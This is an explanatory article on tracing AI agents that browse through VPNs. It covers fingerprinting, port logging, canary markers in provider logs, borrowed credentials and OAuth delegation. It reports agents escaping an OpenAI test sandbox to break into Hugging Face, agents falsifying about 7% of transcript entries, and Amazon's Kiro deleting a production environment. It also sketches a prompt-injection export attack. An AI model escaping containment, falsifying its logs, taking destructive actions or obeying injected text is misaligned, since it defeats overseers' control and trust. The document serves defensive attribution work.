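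Websites generally do not yet use detection this thorough. Wang and colleagues switched on the two AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. It blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' browsing agents still completed their tasks. The result does not cover Cloudflare's paid services, which may block more agents.

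### A fingerprint identifies a kind of agent

A perfect score in these experiments means only that the classifier named the right product every time. If two people send ChatGPT Agent to the hospital's website, both visits should get the label "ChatGPT Agent", which doesn't distinguish the two users. A site can use the label to block or slow down a kind of agent, but not to identify the person who sent it.

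An agent that runs in the user's everyday browser is a partial exception. Its browser fingerprint comes largely from the user's computer and can be rare. The 56 students in the study by Wang and colleagues produced 57 different browser fingerprints, although the most common one accounted for 12.5% of their recordings. If the user visited the hospital's site last week and the agent visits today from the same browser, the site may be able to link the two visits despite the VPN. A container with its own browser could prevent this if it does not reveal too many traits of the computer it runs on.

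People's browsing habits can also identify them. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton, Cranor and Christin, which followed 150,000 people over two years and found that they lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new session. When an agent browses, it does the typing and scrolling, but the user still chooses the topics and often the sites. An agent that checks the same three clinics and the same bus timetable every morning might reproduce its user's habits closely enough to be recognisable. Neither of the agent studies tested this.

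### An invented example of a shrinking set

A trait shared by thousands of people can still help identify someone when combined with other traits. In an invented example, 2,000 people use the same exit address on one day, and one of them sends an agent to a hospital's website. The hospital wants to know how many people could have sent it.

Suppose one person in 20 uses this type of agent. Recognising the type reduces the set from 2,000 people to 100. The agent searches in Dutch, the language of one in ten of them, which leaves 10. The visit takes place between nine and ten in the evening, when one in five of those people has an agent running, which leaves two:

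2,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 2

None of the three traits is unusual, but together they reduce the set by a factor of 1,000. They also make visits easier to link. If a second visit with the same traits comes from that address, and the two remaining people are equally likely to have made it, there is a 50% chance that both visits came from the same person. If the website knew only the agent type, the chance would be 1%.

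The multiplication is valid only if the traits are independent, and often they aren't. If Dutch speakers mostly use their agents in the evening, the hour adds little information, and the final set might contain eight people instead of two. A mistake about the agent type would be worse, because it would exclude the real user from the set.

The hospital would also have to estimate these proportions, since it has no list of the VPN's customers. Even if it narrowed the set to one customer, it would need other information to find that person's name.

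Changing exit addresses can make the starting set larger. If the hospital can tell only that a visit came from somewhere in a VPN with 100,000 users, the same three traits leave 100 people instead of two. But if a VPN company reserved some exit addresses for a new agent product with few customers, the hospital could tell from the address alone that the visitor was an agent, and the starting set would be small. Bitdefender does not say in its announcement whether agents share exit addresses with its other VPN customers.

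### Direct routes back to the user

An agent often identifies the user to a site directly, most obviously by logging in, for example at the hospital's patient portal. The site then doesn't need statistics to work out who the user is.

Many tasks require personal details even without an account. In the study by Wang and colleagues, agents filled in a flight-booking form with made-up traveller and payment details, but a person who wants to board the plane has to give a real name. An online shop likewise needs a delivery address. Bitdefender advertises its tool for transactions, where masking the IP address does the least to keep the user anonymous to the seller.

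A website that learns a customer's name on one visit can attach it to other visits that it links to the same customer. If the agent compares prices at a shop in the morning and places an order there in the afternoon, the shop gets the name only with the order. If it can link the two visits, it can add the morning's searches to the customer's record. Separate containers prevent the shop from linking the visits with a cookie, but it can still link them by a distinctive combination of traits or an unusual product that appears in both.

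The wording of a search can also identify the user. A search for "lithium and ibuprofen" could come from almost anyone with that prescription. If the agent adds that the patient has one kidney, drives a school bus and lives in a particular village, the hospital's staff may know who it is. The agent may take these details from earlier in the conversation to get a better answer, even if the user didn't include them in the search request.

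Personal links are easier to overlook. Links in newsletters and appointment reminders often contain a code unique to the recipient. If the user pastes such a link into the assistant and the agent opens it, the code identifies the recipient. Wang and colleagues used the same technique to tell their recordings of different visitors apart without relying on cookies or IP addresses. They gave each visitor a web address with its own random ten-character path.

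The last route is a technical leak. Digital Trends describes one in which the AI application bypasses Bitdefender's tool and uses its own networking tools. If this happens during a visit that began through the VPN, the site may be able to link the home IP address to the earlier requests.

*NordVPN vs Bitdefender VPN*, a comparison by the product-testing site RTINGS updated in July 2026, reports that Bitdefender's ordinary VPN let some of the computer's DNS lookups go outside the encrypted tunnel. The user's internet provider or DNS provider could therefore learn the names of some sites the user contacted. RTINGS found no leak of the home IP address in the browser, so websites would normally still receive only the exit address.

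Gray's review, by contrast, found no DNS leaks in the same VPN. The two results may be compatible, because RTINGS detected the leak only in the wider system's DNS lookups, not in the browser. A test page opened in a browser could miss it.

RTINGS also found a fault that could expose the home address to websites. The kill switch worked when the internet connection dropped, but traffic left outside the tunnel after the VPN software crashed and after the computer restarted. *Bitdefender VPN VPN Review* (2025) describes the same failures. (The review also lists "IP leaks" among the product's drawbacks, although its own results show none in the browser.)

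These tests were run before Bitdefender released the agent tool, which opens its tunnels differently and may not share the faulty parts. Testing it similarly would have to include checking the lookups made inside the container, and whether a request fails or goes out over the home connection when a tunnel breaks.

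## Tracing an agent's action to a responsible account

A fingerprint can reveal which kind of agent visited the hospital's website, but not who sent it. If the agent causes damage, the hospital needs to reach someone who can stop the agent and answer for the damage. Attribution means linking an observed action to the agent session, account and operator behind it. When the agent uses a VPN, the records needed to make that link are spread across at least three organisations and the user's own laptop.

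### The chain of records

An investigator who starts from the website's log has to work through six links:

| Link | Who holds the record | How long it may exist | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit address | The website, in its server log | Until the site clears its old logs | The site did not log enough detail about the connection |
| VPN customer | The VPN company | Possibly only while the connection is open | The company keeps no connection logs, or the customer signed up with false details |
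| Device | The VPN company, if it stores device identifiers; the device itself | As long as the company's policy allows | Several people or machines share one subscription |
| Agent session | The assistant's history on the laptop; the disposable workspace | The history until the user deletes it; the workspace until the task ends | The tool or the user deletes the record |
| Model account | The model provider, which logs calls to the model against an account | Until the provider deletes the log | The model runs on the operator's own hardware, or the log has expired |
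| Operator | The model provider's registration and payment records | Usually at least as long as the account exists | Someone stole or shared the account, or registered it under a false name |

Record retention periods can only be stated roughly because they depend on each company's policy and on local law. Billing details and other records that identify people tend to be kept longest. Records that connect a person to a particular request are kept for much less time, and a single missing one can stop an investigation.

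An investigator can also start with the model provider, which can link a session to an account without the VPN company's help if someone can tell it which session to look for.

### One request from a shared exit address

In an invented case, a user asks an assistant how soon a hospital can do the regular blood test that people on lithium need. The booking page shows available times only to visitors who fill in a form. The agent fills it in with an invented name, gets no clear answer and tries again. By the time it stops, it has booked all 60 available appointments that week. The last request reaches the hospital at 21:42:17 UTC on 5 October 2026, from the exit address 203.0.113.20.

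The hospital can look up the address and find that it belongs to a VPN company. Suppose this company does keep connection logs. They show that 400 customers were using the exit address at that second, so the address and time are not enough to identify one of them.

The missing detail is the source port, a number sent with the address on every connection. When many customers share an exit address, the VPN server gives their connections different ports and uses them to return each reply to the right customer. The last request the hospital received came from port 51514. If the hospital logged that number, the VPN company can look up which customer was using it.

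The time has to be accurate too, because there are only 65,536 port numbers and a busy server soon reuses them. In this example, customer A had port 51514 until 21:41:50, and customer B, the user in question, had it from 21:42:05. If the hospital's clock is 40 seconds slow, the hospital logs B's request at 21:41:37, and the VPN company would name customer A instead.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, addressed this problem in RFC 6302, *Internet-Facing Server Logging* (Durand, 2011). It recommends that servers that log visitors' addresses also record the source port, the transport protocol and a time accurate to the second. The time should preferably be in UTC and come from a traceable source. The protocol matters because the two common ones, TCP and UDP, number their ports separately, so two customers can have port 51514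 at once, one over TCP and the other over UDP.

Bortzmeyer (2011), in *RFC 6302 : Logging recommendations for Internet facing servers*, connects the advice to log source ports to the growing practice of sharing addresses as IPv4 ran out. But *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, a draft submitted to the IETF, reports that police find it increasingly difficult to identify suspects behind shared addresses because servers do not routinely log source ports.

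Without the port, the hospital's best hope would be that the VPN company had also recorded which sites its customers visited. Those records might reduce the 400 customers to the three who were connected to the hospital at the time. But the company would have to keep a browsing history for every customer, whereas a log of ports can identify customer B without one.

Logging ports also reduces privacy, since the same record helps identify visitors who have done nothing wrong. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (2014), a message to an IETF mailing list, mentions concerns about RFC 6302 that arose after revelations about surveillance.

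### What a VPN company without connection logs can answer

Suppose instead that the VPN company keeps no connection logs. It can still confirm that 203.0.113.20 is one of its addresses, and probably say which server used it and in which country. It also has a list of paying customers, so if the hospital already suspects one of them, it can confirm that the person has a subscription. But it cannot say who was using port 51514 at 21:42:17, even if the hospital recorded the port and time correctly.

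The company had that information briefly. While a connection is open, the server has to know which customer to send the replies to. A customer of an ordinary VPN may stay connected to one server all evening, so a very quick investigator might find the connection still open. A per-task connection closes when the agent finishes, probably before anyone at the hospital has noticed the bookings. If the agent comes back, the company could start recording its connections, voluntarily or under a court order.

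A "no logs" promise is also vague. It can mean that a company does not record which sites its customers visit, or that it does not record when they connect and which exit address they get. A company that makes only the first promise may still be able to identify customer B.

Bitdefender's privacy policy gives no retention period for connection data, as Gray noted of its ordinary VPN, so the company's position is hard to judge. Even if it still had this data a week later, it could trace the hospital's request only if it had also recorded which customer was using which exit address and port.

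### What disappears with the workspace

If the VPN company names customer B, the investigator still has to find out what happened on the user's laptop. The best place to look would be the disposable workspace, which held the browser's history and cookies, the pages as the agent received them, and perhaps a log of each request. All of that is lost if the tool deleted the workspace without first exporting a log.

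The hospital still has its own log and the 60 bookings, and the assistant and the model provider may both have kept the conversation, including its tool calls. These records can show that the user asked about free appointments and that the model decided to fill in the form.

Records that trace a form submission to an account may not show why the form was sent 60 times. The model may have asked for it to be sent 60 times, in which case the model made the mistake. Or the model may have asked once, and the software in the container kept resending the form because the connection was slow, in which case the company that wrote the software is at fault. The conversation might be enough to tell which happened, but if it is incomplete, a log from the container is needed.

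A useful log could be short, listing only when the container started and stopped, which exit addresses and ports it used, and the time and destination of each request. The tool would have to store the log outside the container so that it remains after the container is deleted. But if an agent visits sites for a person with a new lithium prescription, the list of those sites is also a record of that person's illness. Users who choose a disposable workspace for privacy may not want such a list to exist, or may want to keep the only copy themselves.

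### The same request from a home address

Without a VPN, the investigator would take the household's public address to the internet provider. If only that household uses the address, the address and the time are enough to find the subscriber. If households share the address through carrier-grade address translation, the hospital again needs the source port, and the provider needs a record of which household was using that port at the time.

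A successful trace of a home IP address leads to the person who pays the internet bill, who could be the user, a flatmate or a landlord. The router tracks which device sent a request while the connection is open, but many home routers keep no lasting record of this. Even if an investigator finds the right device, the IP address does not show whether a person or an agent made the request.

*Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an IP address or a device's identity alone cannot fully represent an agent, because an agent can run on several devices, move between them and act for different people. The paper lists questions that a packet's source leaves open, such as which agent is acting, on whose behalf and under what authority.

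A home IP address is still the easier starting point, because it usually leads to a household where somebody can examine the devices. Tracing a request through a VPN also requires the VPN company's connection logs, which may not exist. If the company does keep them, it may be able to identify the user more precisely than the internet provider can, because a subscription often belongs to one person. With a tool like Bitdefender's, which carries only the agent's requests, a match in the log would also suggest that the request came from the agent and not the user's own browser.

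### Searching the model provider's logs

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) approaches tracing from the model provider's side. It argues that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use the same networks and accounts and leave similar traces. Tracing them is difficult because the evidence is split between the victim and the provider. The victim can see what the agent did, but not which provider, session or account was behind it. The provider has detailed logs for each account, but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world and has no efficient way to find one session among all those that were running.

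Their solution is to put a distinctive marker, which they call a canary, into something the agent will read. When the agent passes the text to its model, the marker ends up in the provider's log. The protocol has five steps:

1. The victim reports the incident to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority places a marker in content that the agent is about to read, for example a reply in a chat or a web page.
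3. It records when the agent read the marker and sets a narrow time window around that moment, wide enough to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
4. It sends the marker and the window to each participating model provider.
5. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window. If it finds the marker, it looks up the account, and can then warn the operator, suspend the account or pass the result to the authority.

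The authority can place the marker directly if the agent answers messages or phone calls. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next. This is fairly easy if the agent keeps returning to one page or is working through a list of a company's employees. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the marker and the search finds nothing, but the mistake does not incriminate anyone else.

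The protocol never uses the agent's IP address, so it works the same way whether the request came from a home connection or a VPN. Deleting the workspace doesn't affect the provider's copy of the text.

In the hospital example, the marker may already exist. Chocron and colleagues count any piece of text as a marker if it is long enough and unique among the sessions in the search window. Suppose the booking page displayed a different confirmation code for each of the 60 appointments, and the assistant sent those codes to the model provider with the rest of the page when the agent read it. An authority acting for the hospital could ask providers to search for one of the codes in sessions from around 21:42:17 UTC. The hospital might not know which provider to ask, but a fingerprint of the agent could narrow the list of providers.

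### Lexical and semantic markers

A confirmation code is a lexical marker, which the provider finds by searching for an exact sequence of characters. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a made-up reference code in a support message. Searching for such markers takes little compute, and a random code is very unlikely to turn up in another session by chance.

These codes are also easy to lose, even when no one intends to hide anything. A voice agent's speech recognition may mishear the code, a browsing agent may summarise the page before passing it to the model, and a long conversation may be shortened to save space. A semantic marker is meant to survive these changes because it is a property of the content, such as the mood of a caller, the topic of a message or the layout of a page, which the provider detects with a classifier.

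A single property of this kind identifies nobody, since many callers are angry. The authority therefore picks several properties (*k* in Chocron and colleagues' notation) at random from a longer list and works all of them into the content. The provider reports a match if it finds at least *m* of them in one session.

An invented calculation shows why combinations help. If each of five properties appears by chance in one conversation in ten, independently of the others, the probability that at least three appear together is:

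10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Requiring a combination of properties thus narrows the match from 10% of conversations to fewer than 1%. Because the combination needs only three of the five properties, a conversation can still match if the classifier misses two.

### Results of the tests

Chocron and colleagues tried both kinds of marker on conversational agents, web-scraping agents, and agents that solve hacking exercises in an isolated environment.

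With lexical markers, the search recovered every reference code the team had put into a conversation and every random identifier in the exercises' server responses. Results in the web tests depended on how the agent's software processed the page. Simple text-extraction programs kept almost all of the visible markers that the team plotted. Extraction by a language model lost more, but each of the eight best markers still got through more than 60% of the time. It is therefore sensible to put a code in visible text, where a booking confirmation normally appears.

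For semantic markers, the team reports how many marked sessions the search found and how many unmarked sessions it wrongly matched. These are the results for five properties when the operator does nothing to avoid detection:

| Type of agent | Properties required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
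| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low rate in the last column can produce many false matches, because a provider searches many unrelated sessions for each one it is looking for. If 10,000 conversations are active during the window, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches. For web agents, the figure would be about 1,060. Requiring all five properties on a web page lowers the rate to 2.0%, or 200 sessions, but the search then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages.

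Using more properties improves the results. When the search used nine properties and required four to match, it found 99.4% of the marked conversations. The authority could also repeat the procedure with new properties later in the same conversation. If the false matches in the two rounds were independent, about two of the 10,000 innocent conversations would match both times.

Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list of candidates for people to review. The false matches support treating it that way, because a provider that suspended every listed account would punish mostly innocent customers. A match on a random code is much stronger evidence than a place on the list.

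The percentages might also change in practice. A language model wrote the conversations, all of them twelve turns long. The rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and exercises were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text. The team did not test how much this helped. The tests ran on the team's own data, so they do not show how the search would perform on a large provider's live logs.

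### What the protocol depends on

The protocol works only if a provider hosts the model. It covers open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) when a company hosts them for its customers, but an operator who runs one on their own machines creates no log at a provider. Chocron and colleagues argue that most capable agents, including many that criminals use, depend on hosted models because these are better and easier to set up.

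Tracing works only if the provider has kept a log of each call's text and account. The team assumes that the provider stores this log for a limited time, so a slow investigation could fail. The authority must also be able to put a marker where the agent will read it. The hospital's codes were already there, but a victim who notices the damage after the agent has left may have no text that can serve as a marker.

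Finally, everyone has to trust the provider to search honestly and to refuse improper requests. If it granted them, a shop could report a harmless price-comparing agent to find out who its user is. Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from authenticated parties with a legitimate reason, limit how many they can make, and record each one for later audit. The provider runs the search internally, so the authority does not see unrelated conversations.

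A successful trace ends at an account. If the account belongs to a company that resells access to the model, that company has to identify its own customer. If several people share the account, its log may not record who gave the agent its task, and the law may hold someone other than the account holder responsible.

The team accepts that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining records from several companies. It objects that this takes too long when agents can cause incidents at machine speed. The objection seems plausible, but the figures cited for it are indirect. They cover the growing number of reported software vulnerabilities and a forecast of how many business applications will include agents, not the number of harmful acts that nobody could trace.

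### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A July 2026 case illustrates the split between victim and provider. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when some of the agents escaped their isolated environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows how much a victim can learn alone. The company had detected the attack, removed the intruder, analysed a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous system of agents was responsible. But it did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was hosted or open-weight, so it could not tell whether any provider had relevant logs.

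Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the agents had set up a base outside OpenAI, in a coding environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. An investigator who traced the base's address would have reached an uninvolved third party before reaching the operator.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the company made the connection. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's own security monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, but nothing at that stage linked the activity to Hugging Face.

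The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files from an account the agents had used at an outside storage service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. It also reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

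In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs the same sequence from an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. He highlights that when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked, it learned that they already had been. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face published a more detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

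The credentials unintentionally served the same purpose as a lexical marker. They were distinctive pieces of text that appeared in both the victim's and the provider's records, and comparing them connected the two investigations. Chocron and colleagues point out that Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack traffic to OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

This was an easy case in some respects. OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so the last steps of the trace lay within one company, and it cooperated. Even so, the connection came a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the agents had belonged to an unknown customer, OpenAI would also have had to find the right account and establish who controlled it.

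The provider's records were essential for working out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face's logs could not have contained the agents' reasoning, because it never reached the company's servers.

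OpenAI gave METR this material, which was missing a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's remit, so the METR report does not independently confirm how the two companies made the link.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had falsified some entries, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. All the cases METR found were small in scale, but an investigator cannot rely on a log exported from a disposable workspace if the agent could alter it before the tool saved it. A program that the agent cannot control should write the log from outside the workspace.

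## Agents that act under a person's login or a shared account

When an agent logs in, the service immediately gets a name, but it may be the wrong one. A borrowed credential is a login, key or token that was issued to a person or a shared account but is used by an agent. In the lithium example, the agent borrows the user's credential if it signs in to the hospital's patient portal with the user's password or works in a browser where the user is already logged in.

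Suppose a booking clerk at a hospital, M. de Vries, has two agents. A scheduling agent moves appointments when a doctor is ill, and a reminder agent writes to patients and reads their replies. Both need access to the hospital's appointment system.

### Four ways to give an agent access

The hospital can let the agents use de Vries's login, meaning her password or the cookie that keeps her browser signed in. The system then treats everything the agents do as hers.

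The hospital can also let its agents use a shared service account, which belongs to a job rather than a person. For example, it may have created a "frontdesk" account years ago for temporary staff and a few programs, and they all use the same password.

A workload identity is a credential issued to a piece of software, such as the reminder program. When the program uses this credential, the log records its actions under the program's name. However, if the program runs one agent for each of ten clerks, all ten agents appear under that name.

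Finally, the hospital can register each agent and give it an identity of its own.

| Arrangement | Name in the log | Access the agent gets | Who loses access if the hospital disables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries's own login | De Vries | Everything de Vries can do | De Vries and both her agents |
| Shared service account | "frontdesk" | Everything the account can do | Every person and program that uses the account |
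| Workload identity | The reminder program | Whatever the hospital allows the program | The agents of all ten clerks |
| The agent's own identity | That agent | Whatever the hospital allows that agent | That agent only |

Only the personal login and the shared account are borrowed credentials. A workload identity or an agent's own identity shows that software acted, but not necessarily for whom. If de Vries and a colleague both instruct one registered agent, the agent's name in the log does not show which of them requested an action.

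### How many organisations let agents borrow credentials

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, surveyed IT and security professionals about these arrangements in January 2026. It received 228 online responses from organisations of various sizes and locations (Baron, 2026). Aembit, which sells identity and access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. CSA's analysts interpreted the answers.

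One question asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The figures add up to 174% because respondents could choose several answers. A company may, for example, let a coding agent use an engineer's login and give a monitoring agent its own identity. Respondents could also have chosen both the 43% answer and the 31% answer, so the share who reported at least one kind of borrowed credential is between 43% and 74%.

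Baron's heading for this finding states that most AI agents borrow an identity. The answers do not support that, because the survey counted organisations and not agents. A company with one agent on a borrowed login and 500 with their own identities could give the same answers as a company with the opposite mix. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), repeats the claim and leaves out the 36% with dedicated identities. (It also states that 85% of organisations use agents in production, although 18% had answered that they use no agents at all.)

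The press release also omits the word "very" from the best-known result, that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. In the body of the report, 32% said they could distinguish them "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, so it may include people who can usually tell the two apart. Separately, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, though only 25% agreed strongly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% of them say they can trace an agent's actions, yet cannot very clearly tell them from a person's. That is plausible if the log alone is not enough and tracing an action takes an investigation.

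In the survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need (21% strongly and 53% somewhat). This is professional opinion about agents in general. Nobody compared actual agents' permissions with their tasks. With 228 responses, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, and Baron does not describe how CSA found the respondents. The survey is good evidence that borrowed credentials are common, but weaker evidence for any exact percentage.

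### Inherited permissions

De Vries can move appointments, cancel a whole clinic and export patients' contact details. Her reminder agent needs only the contact details of tomorrow's patients, but if it uses her login, it can do everything she can, even if nobody decided to grant it that access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) describes this as borrowing permissions along with an identity.

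Baron's figures suggest that organisations often let agents act under a person's login or a shared account. When asked how they determine an agent's access, 23% chose the permissions of the person making the request, 11% chose a shared account, and only 18% chose the agent's own permissions. Convenience is probably one reason, since setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes at least four days at 27% of the organisations, while reusing an existing login takes minutes.

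A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows the risk of giving agents wide permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required.

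Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts.

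The two accounts give different causes, but in both the access was too broad. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, so Amazon is right that the weakness was not unique to AI. But the engineer might have recognised that deletion was a drastic way to make a small change. Neither account makes clear whether Kiro used the engineer's own credential or a separate one with equal permissions. Either way, a role that could not delete the environment would have prevented the outage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

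### Three log entries under one name

Suppose the hospital gives both agents de Vries's login. On 6 October 2026, the appointment system, a web service that the hospital rents, records these invented entries:

| Time (UTC) | User name | IP address | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | m.devries | 198.51.100.7 | Opened the list of appointments |
| 09:14:40 | m.devries | 198.51.100.7 | Moved 12 appointments |
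| 09:31:05 | m.devries | 198.51.100.7 | Exported contact details of 340 patients |

De Vries opened the list herself, the scheduling agent moved the appointments, and the reminder agent exported the contact details. In the log, all three actions look like the work of one person in one office. If a patient complains about the export, the hospital will question de Vries first. She may not know it happened, and she has no easy way to prove she did not do it.

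If three entries appeared under a shared account such as "frontdesk", every person and program with the password would be under suspicion, rather than de Vries specifically.

Now suppose the reminder agent works through a VPN tool with an exit address in Tokyo. The third entry changes to this:

| Time (UTC) | User name | IP address | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:31:05 | m.devries | 203.0.113.45 | Exported contact details of 340 patients |

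The entry shows a new address but is still under de Vries's name. A colleague who knows that only the reminder agent uses the VPN could guess which entry is the agent's. An outsider could equally conclude that de Vries had turned on a VPN to hide the export.

The new address may also trigger an alarm for impossible travel between logins. Amsterdam, where de Vries works in this example, is about 9,300 km from Tokyo. To have made both the second and third entries, she would have had to travel at about 34,000 km/h.

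Such alarms are more likely if the agent logs in again from each disposable workspace, since the country may change each time. The hospital could switch the alarm off for de Vries's account, but then it would also miss a thief who really was in Tokyo. A Dutch exit address would avoid the alarm, but the log would still attribute the agent's actions to de Vries.

### Stopping the agent without stopping the person

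If the hospital decides something is wrong with the reminder agent, the quickest remedy is to disable the account it uses. This also locks out de Vries and her scheduling agent if the reminder agent uses her login, or everyone at the front desk if it uses the shared account. Because a mistake would disrupt other people's work, staff might hesitate and leave the agent running.

In Baron's survey, 49% of respondents said they limit an agent's access by disabling the identity it uses, and 49% said they revoke its active session tokens. Respondents could choose both. Revoking a session is more precise if the agent has its own, because de Vries can stay logged in through hers. But somebody has to work out which session is the agent's, and the log lists both under her name. An agent that still has her password can also log in again.

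Another 42% shut down the machine or environment the agent runs in. This stops the agent without affecting de Vries's account, provided the hospital controls that environment. The company that runs the appointment system could not do this, because the agent runs somewhere else.

### The confused deputy

Outsiders can also exploit borrowed authority. In a confused deputy attack, someone with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for them. The program is the deputy, and it is called confused because it fails to distinguish whose instructions it is carrying out.

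The export of 340 patients' details could have started with a reply to a reminder. Suppose the reply contains hidden text telling any AI assistant to export the contact list and send it to a certain address. The reminder agent treats the text as an instruction and requests the export from the appointment system using de Vries's login. The system confirms that de Vries may export contact details and sends them. The access check works as designed, even though the instruction came from a sender who could not have logged in to the system.

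Traditional confused deputy flaws can be repaired, but David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models are harder to fix. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable" and doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully preventable.

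He therefore recommends limiting the damage with safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement. He cites one rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. A patient cannot export the contact list, so an agent reading a patient's reply should not be able to either. This rule cannot be enforced while the agent uses de Vries's login, unless other software restricts what the agent can do with that login.

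### Delegation in place of impersonation

Instead of borrowing a person's login, an agent can use a credential that names both of them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from the person within the rights the token grants. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and is identified to the system as acting for the person.

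The hospital needs to both name the agent and limit its rights, since neither ensures the other. Even if an impersonation token is limited to one task or a few minutes, the log will still show only de Vries. A delegation token can name both her and the agent while giving the agent all her rights.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, extends OAuth and is not specific to AI agents. For the scheduling agent, an exchange could work like this:

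1. The agent's software contacts the hospital's authorization server, which issues tokens. It sends a subject token that represents de Vries and an actor token that represents the agent.
2. It states which service it wants to use and which permissions it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and the hospital's policy. De Vries's token can include a field called "may_act", which lists who is allowed to act for her.
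4. The server issues a new token that names both de Vries and the agent.
5. The agent presents the new token to the appointment system, which can record both names.

The new token could contain these fields, with the values simplified:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | m.devries | The person for whom the agent acts |
| act (actor) | scheduling-agent | The agent that is acting |
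| aud (audience) | appointment-system | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | move-appointments | What the agent may do there |
| exp (expiry) | 09:20 | When the token stops working |

An impersonation token would look the same as a delegation token, except that it would lack the "act" field. The standard makes the actor token optional, and delegation is impossible if the agent's software leaves it out. Even when the software includes it, the server can decide whether to issue a token that names both the person and the agent.

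With delegation, and a token for the reminder agent that permits it only to read tomorrow's contact details, the log from 6 October would look different:

| Time (UTC) | On behalf of | Actor | IP address | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | m.devries | | 198.51.100.7 | Opened the list of appointments |
| 09:14:40 | m.devries | scheduling-agent | 198.51.100.7 | Moved 12 appointments |
| 09:31:05 | m.devries | reminder-agent | 203.0.113.45 | Refused: export of 340 patients' details |

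The hospital can now disable the reminder agent without locking out de Vries. It can also set its travel alarm to compare locations separately for each actor. The refused request is a useful warning because attackers often need several attempts. David C recommends monitoring failed calls for this reason.

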